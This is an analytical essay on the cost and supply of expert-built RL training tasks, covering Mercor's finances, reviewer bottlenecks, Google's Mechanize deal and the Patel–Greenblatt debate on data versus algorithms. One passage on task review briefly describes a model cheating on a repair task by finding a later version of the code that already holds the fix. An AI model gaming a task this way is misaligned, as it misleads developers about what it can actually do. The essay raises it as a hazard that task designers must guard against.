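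This excludes the environments and the developer's own engineers, and it treats labour and compute as fixed amounts per task, although a developer can substitute one for the other. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), the recording of the May 2025 interview, Patel asked whether models would need a custom environment for every skill, which might take a decade of grinding work. He was told that this is a question of efficiency. A developer can pay people to break a task into steps and reward each one, or reward only the final result and pay for more attempts.

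### When does a skill pay for itself?

*The data black hole at the center of AI* compares a model to a person who had to read every public GitHub repository before becoming a competent programmer. It would be absurd to train a person this way, who could then work on only one project at a time, but a model's developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

Suppose teaching a model a new kind of task takes 2,000 training tasks at $3,400 each, or $6.8 million in total. That is less than a cent per use if the model does this kind of task a billion times, but $680 per use if it does it 10,000 times.

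Whether the investment pays off also depends on who gets the benefit. In the earlier example of the banker's workbook, an expert cost $750 and the AI cost $166, including an hour of checking. At a saving of $584 each, 11,600 workbooks would cover the $6.8 million. But the bank gets that saving, while the developer earns only its profit on each $16 sale. If half of each sale is profit, the developer needs 850,000 sales to recover the $6.8 million.

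A company that teaches a model a new skill may not have long to profit from it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that competitors can learn from a model's answers, and cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Billions of people could end up using a skill without paying the company that taught it. The original developer also reuses much of its earlier work when it improves the model.

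In the May 2025 interview, Sholto Douglas made the strongest case for paying. According to Patel's transcript, he thought getting enough of the right data would be "trivially worthwhile" compared with the salaries at stake, even if algorithms stopped improving, which he didn't expect. Bricken said this would hold even if people had to spoon-feed the model every task.

Douglas's claim is about whether the data is worth its price, which depends on how much data counts as enough. When Patel pressed him, he talked about training on "every screen in America" and said developers could then design RL tasks very different from those possible with today's internet. No supplier sells that kind of data for $1,000 a task. Bricken said the data was easy enough to collect but gave no figures.

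Results from Mercor, which sells training tasks, suggest that 2,000 tasks may be far too few. Its 1,928 tasks raised the model's first-attempt success rate on a separate test from 16% to 27%, so it still failed almost three times out of four. In an earlier project, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled another model's score, with no clear sign of the improvement levelling off. A stronger model would start from a higher score, but neither project came close to making its model reliable.

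### Common tasks and rare ones

For common work, Douglas's conclusion holds even if the cost estimate is far too low. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, or about 20 tasks per occupation. At $6.8 million per task, teaching all 20 would cost $136 million. If a million people do the job at $100,000 a year each, that is 0.14% of their combined annual pay. If it took ten times as many training tasks, the cost would still be only 1.4%.

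In an occupation with 500 people, the same $136 million is almost three years' pay for everyone in it. Few developers would spend that much, and any that did would have fewer experts to hire and less published text to start from. Spread over the whole list, the $1 billion in the example buys only about 16 training tasks per item, far fewer than 2,000, though many items are physical work that a model can't do on a computer.

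Some kinds of task are too rare to be worth teaching. Suppose the most common kind has a billion possible sales, the second half a billion, the third a third of a billion, and so on through a million kinds. If a kind needs 850,000 sales to cover the cost of teaching it, only the first 1,176 are worth teaching, but they make up 53% of all the work. Cutting the cost of teaching to a tenth raises that share to 69%. For every kind to be worth teaching, the cost would have to fall 850-fold. The real distribution is unknown, but if it has a long tail of rare tasks, the first half of the work is much cheaper to automate than the second.

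A common occupation can also include many rare tasks. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the example of software engineers, who deal every day with problems quite unlike the training data. Patel writes there that he would bet on demand for human software engineers being higher in 2028 than when he wrote the essay. A list of 20 broad tasks per occupation hides the rare ones. "Fix faults in software" is one item, but a fault in a hospital's 30-year-old billing system may occur only once. No developer can recover the cost of 2,000 training tasks from that one repair, so a model will be able to make it only if what it learned from other repairs transfers.

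## Can AI companies hire and manage enough people to build training tasks?

To teach a model a skill, a developer needs people to write the training tasks and other people to check them. It can employ them itself or use a supplier such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake or Turing. These firms used to sell mostly human-labelled examples, and now sell RL environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the suppliers' main attraction is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

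### A market of part-time experts

Mercor's finances are the best documented. Its annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By June 2026 it had reached $2 billion, according to a report by The Information that 茄子 relays, so it had doubled about every three and a half months since March 2025. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build general-purpose models. Surge reportedly took in $1.2 billion in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025). On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel spoke of a "deca-billion-dollar" data industry. Mercor and Surge account for only a few billion dollars a year, but there are other suppliers, and developers also pay for teams of their own.

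Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had valued the company at $20 billion and that its network had more than five million experts. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he said that experts had worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, which equals about 5,000 people working full time. The average across five million people is half an hour each, so most of the network must do little or no paid work for Mercor.

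The same figures allow a rough estimate of pay. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Because sales were rising, second-quarter revenue was probably at least half of that and at most $500 million, which is three months' revenue at June's level. Contractors' pay therefore averaged about $80–130 an hour, well above the $30 reported for Surge and somewhat below the $150 that OpenAI paid former bankers. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, most of the contractors used to work for law firms, investment banks and similar employers, and some still have their day jobs.

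Developers are also building more environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Building in-house avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps a developer's training plans private. Developers have had problems with suppliers' security and neutrality. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and hadn't resumed it by July. Other customers reportedly left Scale AI, another supplier, in June 2025, the month it sold 49% of itself to Meta for $14.3 billion. They presumably didn't want a competitor to see what they were training their models to do.

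### Are the experts themselves scarce?

In *Sweatshop data is over*, published in July 2025, Mechanize argues that outsourced piecework is obsolete. Workers paid a few dollars an hour could label the text and images that early chatbots needed, because almost any instruction helped. Current models know the basics but fail at long projects. To teach a model the job of an infrastructure engineer, for example, a training environment has to test whether the systems the model builds keep working when a part fails, resist attacks and cope with more traffic. Mechanize doubts that even highly skilled contractors can design such environments in occasional sessions. It wants full-time specialists who spend months on the work, and considers their unwritten knowledge the scarce input.

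Mechanize was right that developers would want experts. Foody dates their move away from cheap crowd work to around 2024. But a year after Mechanize's essay, Mercor was selling developers far more work than before and still relied on contractors, even for tasks that take a person up to a month. Those sales don't show whether the work teaches models to do the long projects Mechanize had in mind.

If experts in general were scarce, their pay should be rising and reducing the margins of the firms that hire them. There is little sign of this. OpenAI's bankers got $150 an hour in late 2025, and Foody used the same rate as his example of an expert's pay in mid-2026. Two quoted rates are weak evidence of a trend, but Mercor's margins are better evidence. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company expects 46% next year.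 A middleman struggling to find experts would expect its margin to fall. Some of the improvement may come from ready-made datasets, which Mercor can sell to several customers. A shortage in one small field could also exist without moving these averages.

A lack of cash doesn't seem to be holding developers back either. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments is less than 1% of the cash, short-term investments and credit it had available in the third quarter of 2026.

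### Why twice the budget doesn't buy twice the tasks

The people who sell environments mostly complain that it is hard to make more tasks at the quality customers require. One founder told Barber and Denain that this was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. A researcher at a smaller AI developer said it was hard to find people who could oversee the work. An overseer has to keep contractors motivated and notice when they hand in something a chatbot wrote.

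The overseer also has to anticipate how a model might cheat. For example, a model asked to fix a piece of software may find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Spotting this in advance takes long experience with AI models, and judging whether the task resembles real work takes knowledge of the field. Few people have both, and several interviewees thought this combination mattered more than training in machine learning.

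Checking tasks also takes a lot of work. Foody says that Mercor makes ten rollouts of a task, scores them, and has software and people check that the scores make sense. He says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, which would mean checking 500,000 rollouts. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 full-time reviewers. Orders of that size can't be typical, since at the $2,000 per task he mentions, a single order would cost the equivalent of 60% of Mercor's revenue in June.

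Suppose a developer orders 50,000 tasks a month and has enough good reviewers to check them all. If 80% of checked tasks are sound, it gets 40,000 sound tasks and 10,000 faulty ones. The developer doubles its order but can't find more reviewers, so half the tasks go unchecked. If 40% of unchecked tasks are sound, it now gets 60,000 sound tasks and 40,000 faulty ones. The developer pays the writers twice as much for 50% more sound tasks and gets four times as many faulty ones.

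A company with more money can hire reviewers from its competitors, but, as with chips, this doesn't increase the industry's total supply. If training a new reviewer takes six months alongside an experienced one, and each experienced reviewer takes one trainee at a time, the number of reviewers can at most double every six months, whatever the budget. Mercor's revenue has doubled much faster than that. Either reviewers learn faster, software does more of the checking, or Mercor checks its tasks less thoroughly than it used to, but its revenue doesn't show which.

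Developers also have to decide which tasks to order. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said that training environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones they wanted and how to structure them, and much less because they had hired more experts. If he is right, a developer that doubled its budget in 2024 would have bought more tasks without choosing or structuring them any better.

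### Teaching a model that already knows the answer

The linguistics expert in Palazzolo's article for The Information could write three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't do. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer would need 2.3 times as much of the expert's time to get the same number of tasks. This is one person in one field, and GPT-5 dates from the summer of 2025, but the problem is probably common. As a model improves, fewer useful tasks remain that it can't do, and fewer people can write them.

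A task that the model never solves may be impossible or badly worded. One founder Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a second expert to solve such tasks without seeing the answer. The hardest tasks can therefore need two experts each, as well as a reviewer.

Longer tasks make this worse. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said that developers mostly don't yet train models on work lasting more than ten hours, and that suppliers need to start building tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. An expert needs half a year to solve a 1,000-hour task once, and a second, independent solution takes another half-year. A rich developer can commission many such tasks at once, but it may wait months to find out it designed them badly. Foody also expects more tasks with simulated colleagues. By his estimate, 60–70% of most people's work tasks involve dealing with others, but only about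 1% of tests for AI models cover this.

### How much of the building AI already does

AI models do much of the routine work of building training tasks. To build one of Mercor's legal environments, a lawyer outlines an old case and lists the emails and files it involved, and AI models help write the documents. The lawyer then writes the tasks and scoring guides with an AI assistant.

Foody says people are most needed for the scoring guide. If Mercor is trying to improve Claude Fable, Fable can't reliably identify mistakes in its own work. It might get half the criteria right, which he says is too unreliable for training. He allows exceptions for mathematics, where software can check answers, and cybersecurity, where one model can attack while another defends. A weak model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one has written, but that doesn't help the developer of the strongest model.

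Mercor stands to gain if people remain necessary. Greenblatt, who sells no training data, thinks AI labour matters more than human labour in building environments, and that models are quite good at it once they have some idea of what the environment should be, but he gave no figures. The two accounts are compatible for code, where a program's tests can grade the work. They conflict on work like legal memos, where somebody has to say what a good one looks like.

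Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries. Those salaries probably don't include the contractors, who receive two-thirds of the company's revenue, so the ratio doesn't necessarily mean that AI already does most of the work.

Even so, AI assistance shifts the shortage from the experts who build tasks to the reviewers who check them. If it halves the time an expert needs to build a task, the same experts can produce twice as many, and reviewers have twice as many to check. Only better automatic checking would reduce the reviewers' load. Whether AI could replace this labour altogether depends largely on how well models can judge work that they can't yet do themselves.

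### What did Google pay for at Mechanize?

Patel, an investor in Mechanize, spoke of Google paying close to $2 billion for it, but both the price and the implication that Google was buying the company need correcting.

Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Google would hire some of the 35 staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology, but would not buy the company, which investors had valued at $500 million earlier in the year. On 12 September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a further Business Insider report that the deal was complete. Tamay Besiroglu, Mechanize's co-founder and chief executive, had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers had reportedly moved too. Mechanize was to continue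 under a new chief executive. IT之家 says the terms are public but gives only the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks, so the final price remains unclear.

At $150 an hour, $1.5 billion would pay for 10 million hours of expert work, which is what Mercor's entire workforce does in a year at its second-quarter pace. If Google really paid anything like this for a licence and a dozen or so people, it wanted people who knew what to build, or technology that would have taken too long to copy. A shortage of ordinary expert hours wouldn't explain the price, because Google could have bought those much more cheaply.

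The price is also far above what Google paid in a similar deal. According to Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026), Google's parent company paid $80–90 million in May for a licence and more than 20 researchers, or at most $4.5 million per researcher. The Mechanize price comes to $43 million per person if all 35 had moved, and $125 million if 12 did.

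But a single price mostly shows what the deal was worth to one buyer in a hurry. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explains that Google's coding agents had a reputation for being worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. To catch up in coding, Google had already spent even more, $2.4 billion, on a similar deal with Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool (Improve the News, *Google Hires Windsurf Leaders in $2.4B Deal After OpenAI Talks Fail*). IT之家 reports that the recruits from Mechanize mainly do mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL. Google seems to have hired them more to do AI research than to write training tasks, so the price reflects the market for researchers at least as much as the market for expert data.

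### AI researchers are a separate shortage

Researchers design the training methods and work out why training runs fail, so a developer can't replace them by hiring more lawyers and bankers. Company accounts don't list researchers' pay separately, so hiring deals are a better guide to what researchers cost in 2026. However, the $4.5 million per person in the Contextual deal went to the researchers' previous employer and doesn't include any salary.

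Money helps AI companies keep researchers, but it isn't enough. Google has plenty and has still lost well-known researchers, including several who worked on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, reports that engineers blame poaching by well-funded rivals, frustration at falling behind in coding, and the appeal of shares in companies that haven't yet gone public. Google can match a salary, but it can't offer pre-IPO shares because it is already public. These moves also don't increase the number of researchers in the industry as a whole.

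## How much of AI progress depends on paid human expertise?

Developers struggle to find and manage enough people to build training tasks, but this slows AI progress only if progress depends on those people's work. Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that it largely does. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed on Patel's podcast in August. Both think better data has been a big part of progress, but they disagree about how much of that data had to come from paid experts, rather than from researchers who filter existing text or AI models that generate their own practice material.

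### Why Patel thinks each skill needs its own experts

Patel's argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* starts from how much models have to read, up to about a million times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood. Learning to drive also takes AI far more data. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life beforehand.

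One objection is that evolution has already done a person's pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, too small to store anything like the terabytes of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a leading model. Another possible objection is that models are trained on so much text because they learn about every profession at once. But neither explains why a model that has finished pre-training still needs so much data for each new skill when, as Patel points out, an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

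Perhaps bigger models would learn from less. Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion connections, against roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. To see how much size could help, he uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs in 2022:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Patel says that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed for the same loss only about tenfold. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short:

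1. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest when the parameter term, *A*/*N*^*α*, is *β*/*α* times the data term, *B*/*D*^*β*.
2. The fitted exponents are about *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, so the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term.
3. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss.
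4. The data term depends on *D*^0.28, so the data can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Giving a model 100 trillion parameters, as many as the brain has connections and 20 times today's count, would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about 4.5. The exact exponents don't matter much. If both were 0.35, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 7.2. For that reduction to reach a factor of 1,000, both exponents would have to be as low as 0.1.

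This assumes that the developer has split its compute between parameters and data optimally for training, which developers usually don't do. Patel and Jerry Han, a student who works with him, point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that companies train leading models on up to 100 times too much data by that standard, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If this means 100 times too many tokens per parameter, then by the same formula, infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed about 200-fold. That is much more than tenfold, but models would still need hundreds or thousands of times as many words as a person. So Patel's conclusion that bigger models of the current kind won't learn as efficiently as people still holds, though the formula can't rule out a new training method that would.

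Patel then argues that because models learn inefficiently, developers need paid experts. RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so he thinks developers need many worked examples from people in every field they want to automate. This step is weaker, because the large amount of data an inefficient learner needs doesn't have to come from people. Patel himself describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses compute to find good attempts and trains the model on them. Where the model already succeeds sometimes and software can check its attempts, inefficient learning is a reason to buy more chips. Experts are most needed where the model almost never succeeds, or where only a person can tell whether it has.

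### Why open models catch up so quickly

Patel's second argument starts from the four-month lag between the best closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. Competitors can train on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, but they can't get the developer's settings and training tricks this way. Patel infers that data drives most progress, since otherwise it would be harder to catch up.

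Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT using 3% of its training compute. Recent savings look even larger. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025.

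However, a model's answers reflect everything that went into making it. If a developer invents a better RL method and its model writes better code as a result, a competitor that trains on this code benefits from the method without learning what it was. We would therefore expect competitors to catch up quickly whether the leader got ahead through expert data or through better training methods. Some methods aren't secret anyway, since DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi K2 have published theirs.

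### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly better data?

Researchers often divide AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning everything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Anson Ho writes in an Epoch AI essay that the second term usually includes better data and may be a misnomer. Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

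Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone made models ten times more efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs aren't that different. One explanation is that most of the gain came from data. Ho says the best argument for this comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who proposed in 2025 that forecasters treat data as a third component, alongside compute and algorithms.

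Millidge's main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model that does far better than Llama 2 from 2023 although its design and training set-up are practically the same. The big change was in the data, as developers had moved from barely filtered web pages to text they had selected, or generated with AI, to suit the tasks they cared about. Millidge also pointed to the roughly $1 billion a year that Surge and Scale AI were each taking in, mostly for labelling data. Filtering and labelling are different kinds of improvement, because filtering web pages takes engineers and compute but hardly any lawyers or bankers. Millidge presented all this as an impression from working in the field, and suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

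Patel and Han ran this kind of experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. A recipe covers the model's design and how it is trained, such as how fast it adjusts its parameters. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They report that the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

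The 2025 recipe and the 2025 data together save less than the product of their separate savings. Multiplying the recipe's factor of 3.7 by the data's factor of 12 gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, which is only about 15 over six years. The share credited to each therefore depends on which is counted first. Counting data at its full 12 leaves the recipe a factor of about 1.25, while counting the recipe at its full 3.7 leaves data a factor of about 4, which is a roughly even split. Data contributes more either way, but "mostly data" is a fair description only when data is counted first.

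The result also may not apply to the largest models. The biggest run used 10^19 operations (single steps of arithmetic), ten million times fewer than the 10^26 that Anthropic uses as a reference point for its own models. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the main achievement of model research was to make huge training runs possible, which an experiment with small runs can't show.

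The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than ordinary web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han put this down to the tests, which use everyday English. A bank or a law firm might rank the two collections differently.

The experiment included no expert-made examples and no AI-generated data. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same giant crawl of the web. For instance, researchers may train a small model to predict which pages will be useful and keep only those. Before the results were out, Greenblatt argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this kind of improvement is research, since it takes chips and experiments rather than experts, and Patel accepted the distinction. The experiment therefore supports Patel's view that data matters, but it didn't test the kind of data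 he says developers need to buy.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined which algorithms made the difference and found that the benefit of some grows with compute. As Epoch AI summarises the paper, switching from an older design, the LSTM, to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total reduction exceeds a factor of 20,000, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data. If that is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from running a few old ideas at larger scale, and further gains will need more chips.

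That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the paper didn't measure gains from better data or from RL. A critic on the LessWrong forum also objects in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that Gundlach tested only six of more than 40 innovations. The critic estimates that one of those left out, a training method called Muon, gives about a twofold saving. Statistical studies of released models may not treat data as a separate factor either. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 models that splits performance between compute, shared algorithmic progress and company-specific advantages. Better data could fall under either of the last two.

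### What Anthropic's figures add

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pre-training results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

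That is cheap by industry standards. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's compute bill for July to September 2026 was about 70 times as large, according to Epoch AI's figures. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all require it.

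*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the limit of 10^26 FLOPs includes RL. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that the limit applies only to "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Other companies may therefore need larger runs.

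"Algorithmic" probably includes better data here, because in both Chinese reports Anthropic contrasts algorithms only with the amount of compute and doesn't give data its own category. This matches the broad usage Epoch AI describes, in which a better-filtered web crawl counts as algorithmic progress and a new set of legal training tasks might too. By contrast, *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up 60% or 80% of AI progress, and counts higher spending on data separately. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence that progress didn't depend mainly on bigger training runs, but it is consistent with both Patel's and Greenblatt's views.

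The figures that he published alongside it say more about RL. Kaplan compares pre-training loss with a capability score, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. 机器之心 reproduces the numbers:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
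| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two predicted text about equally well after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. (Loss, the measure of how well a model predicts text, can be compared only between models from the same company.)

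So post-training can matter a great deal, and developers use most of their expert data there. This supports Patel's case, because the experiment with Han couldn't detect gains from this stage. But RL uses compute, research and training tasks together, and the scores don't show which of them caused the gains, or whether people or software made the tasks.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pre-training loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code before any RL, so new RL environments can't directly explain the change. Better designs, more compute or better pre-training data could, and some of that data may now come from models that have been through RL. According to 机器之心, the same analysis found that OpenAI's capability scores haven't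 accelerated nearly as much as its loss.

### Greenblatt's estimate and his reasons

After the podcast, Greenblatt wrote that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on data points made by human experts were fixed at about $100 million a year. At 25% slower, a year's progress would take 16 months.

This is a bold claim, because $100 million would pay everyone on Mercor's platform for only 25 days. If Anthropic spends a tenth or a twentieth as much on data as on compute, as Greenblatt guessed, its data costs $2–4 billion a year, and the limit would remove at least 95% of that. The real cut would be smaller, because not all of that money pays for human experts. In the CES formula used earlier to compare compute and data, a 95% cut or more slows progress by 13–28% if the elasticity of substitution is 1, but by 48–78% if it is 0.5. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore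 plausible if other inputs can replace expert data fairly easily, but far too low otherwise.

Greenblatt gives several reasons to think they can. The first is the distinction between making data and doing research on data. Patel and Han have measured the benefit of better filtering, at least in small models. Calling filtering research is a choice of definition, but it is useful here because it separates work that needs machine-learning engineers from work that needs bankers.

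He has only fairly recently come to think that AI models and better methods have improved RL environments more than human labour has. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he wrote that AI models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own, and guessed that they might need about three more years. He expected them to give people substantial help before then. He now also argues that most labelling takes decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. Brendan Foody of Mercor says nearly the opposite about scoring guides, which he thinks a model can't write reliably for work it hasn't mastered.

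Greenblatt's best-known examples are mathematics and cybersecurity. Models keep getting better at both, yet Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiring large numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data. The improvement is well documented, but the claim about hiring is only an outsider's impression, and a company that buys tasks through suppliers wouldn't need to advertise for mathematicians itself. These are also the two fields Foody names as exceptions. They show that a developer can do without many experts when the work is easy to check, which a legal memo is not.

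He adds that direct spending on data isn't growing very fast. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's sales, which more than quadrupled between September 2025 and June 2026. Mercor may have taken some of that business from competitors such as Scale AI, but the increase is too large to ignore.

Patel's argument also relies partly on judgement. Patel said on the podcast that a developer in 2022 would have found it very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at coding without any human experts. That may well be true, but Greenblatt's estimate still allows $100 million a year for experts. The two positions are closer than they sound if the first experts in a field are worth much more than later ones.

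On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described an experiment that would come close to settling how much AI progress depends on paid experts. One team would post-train a model using today's methods, internet data and hardly any experts, while another would use 2024 methods and many experts. He expects the first team to do quite well. But he notes that a current model would build the training process for both teams and may not be able to produce a model more capable than itself, so the experimenters would have to choose carefully which model to train. A developer could run the experiment, but it would have to use a lot of compute on a deliberately inferior model.

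### Do skills transfer to fields without training tasks?

If training a model on some tasks also improves it at others, a developer can hire experts in a few fields and spend little on the rest. Greenblatt expects a lot of this transfer. He bets that the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos model look very different from the work customers give it, and that the model handles that work because of transfer and a small amount of realistic data. He also finds it hard to name any kind of mental work at which models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4, even among work that software can't check.

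His most concrete example, based on rough impressions from using the models, is how quickly they learn a large body of code. He thinks a leading model can learn as much in an hour as a person does in a few weeks, whereas Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet could learn only about as much as a person does in a day. He thinks the model then stops improving and never understands the code as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. If the same ability works in a law firm or a chip factory, a model could pick up much of a job by reading documents and asking questions, without hundreds of experts to prepare it.

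Models did improve at unrelated tasks, but transfer isn't the only possible explanation. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, developers also bought training tasks in law, finance, medicine and many other fields, used more compute, and filtered their text better. To isolate the effect of transfer, a researcher would have to train a model by RL in some fields, keep a different field out of its training altogether, and compare its results in that field before and after the RL.

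The capability scores that Kaplan published suggest that RL improved more than one narrow skill, because the index combines many tests and the pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which tasks o3 trained on, so outsiders can't tell which of the tests contained tasks it hadn't trained on.

Mercor's experiments show that training a model on expert-made tasks in consulting, banking and law improves its results on separate tasks in those fields. But the experiments didn't include a second model trained on the same number of AI-made tasks, so they can't show how much of the improvement required experts. They also don't show whether training a model only on banking tasks would have improved its results in law.

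Some anecdotes suggest that a model's skills can fail to transfer even between similar settings. In the comments on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, programmers disagreed about how good GPT-5 was at writing code. One had found it far better in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, than in Cursor, a competitor. Another concluded that OpenAI must have trained the model specifically for Codex, though Codex may simply have been the better tool. Still, if a model needs special training to write code well in a particular tool, it will probably need some to move from banking to law.

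Patel and Greenblatt agreed in the podcast that this is a factual question on which their intuitions differ. Patel doubts that skill at long, checkable tasks will carry over to persuading a president or running Google. He said a clever graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that someone who learns quickly would do a pretty good job after some time to train, practise and talk to people, because most fields are fairly shallow. Most office work falls between fixing code and negotiating with Iran, and both offered only impressions about it.

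### Were better environments already part of the trend?

In 2025, some people predicted that a sudden supply of good RL environments would produce a sudden jump in AI ability, because companies had increased the compute for RL but spent it on bad environments. Greenblatt disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and would continue to. He argued that progress looks steady because developers keep finding new improvements, each of which seems like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would slow without the next one.

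Environments can still be important under this argument. Greenblatt expected their quality to matter a lot, though probably not to be the biggest factor. If he is right, a steady trend can hide a dependence on new training tasks, because the trend continues only as long as developers keep making better ones.

Later measurements show that progress did speed up, but mostly before Greenblatt wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which developers train by RL to work through a problem before answering. Greenblatt already thought that RL and reasoning models had probably pushed progress in 2025 somewhat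 above its earlier trend.

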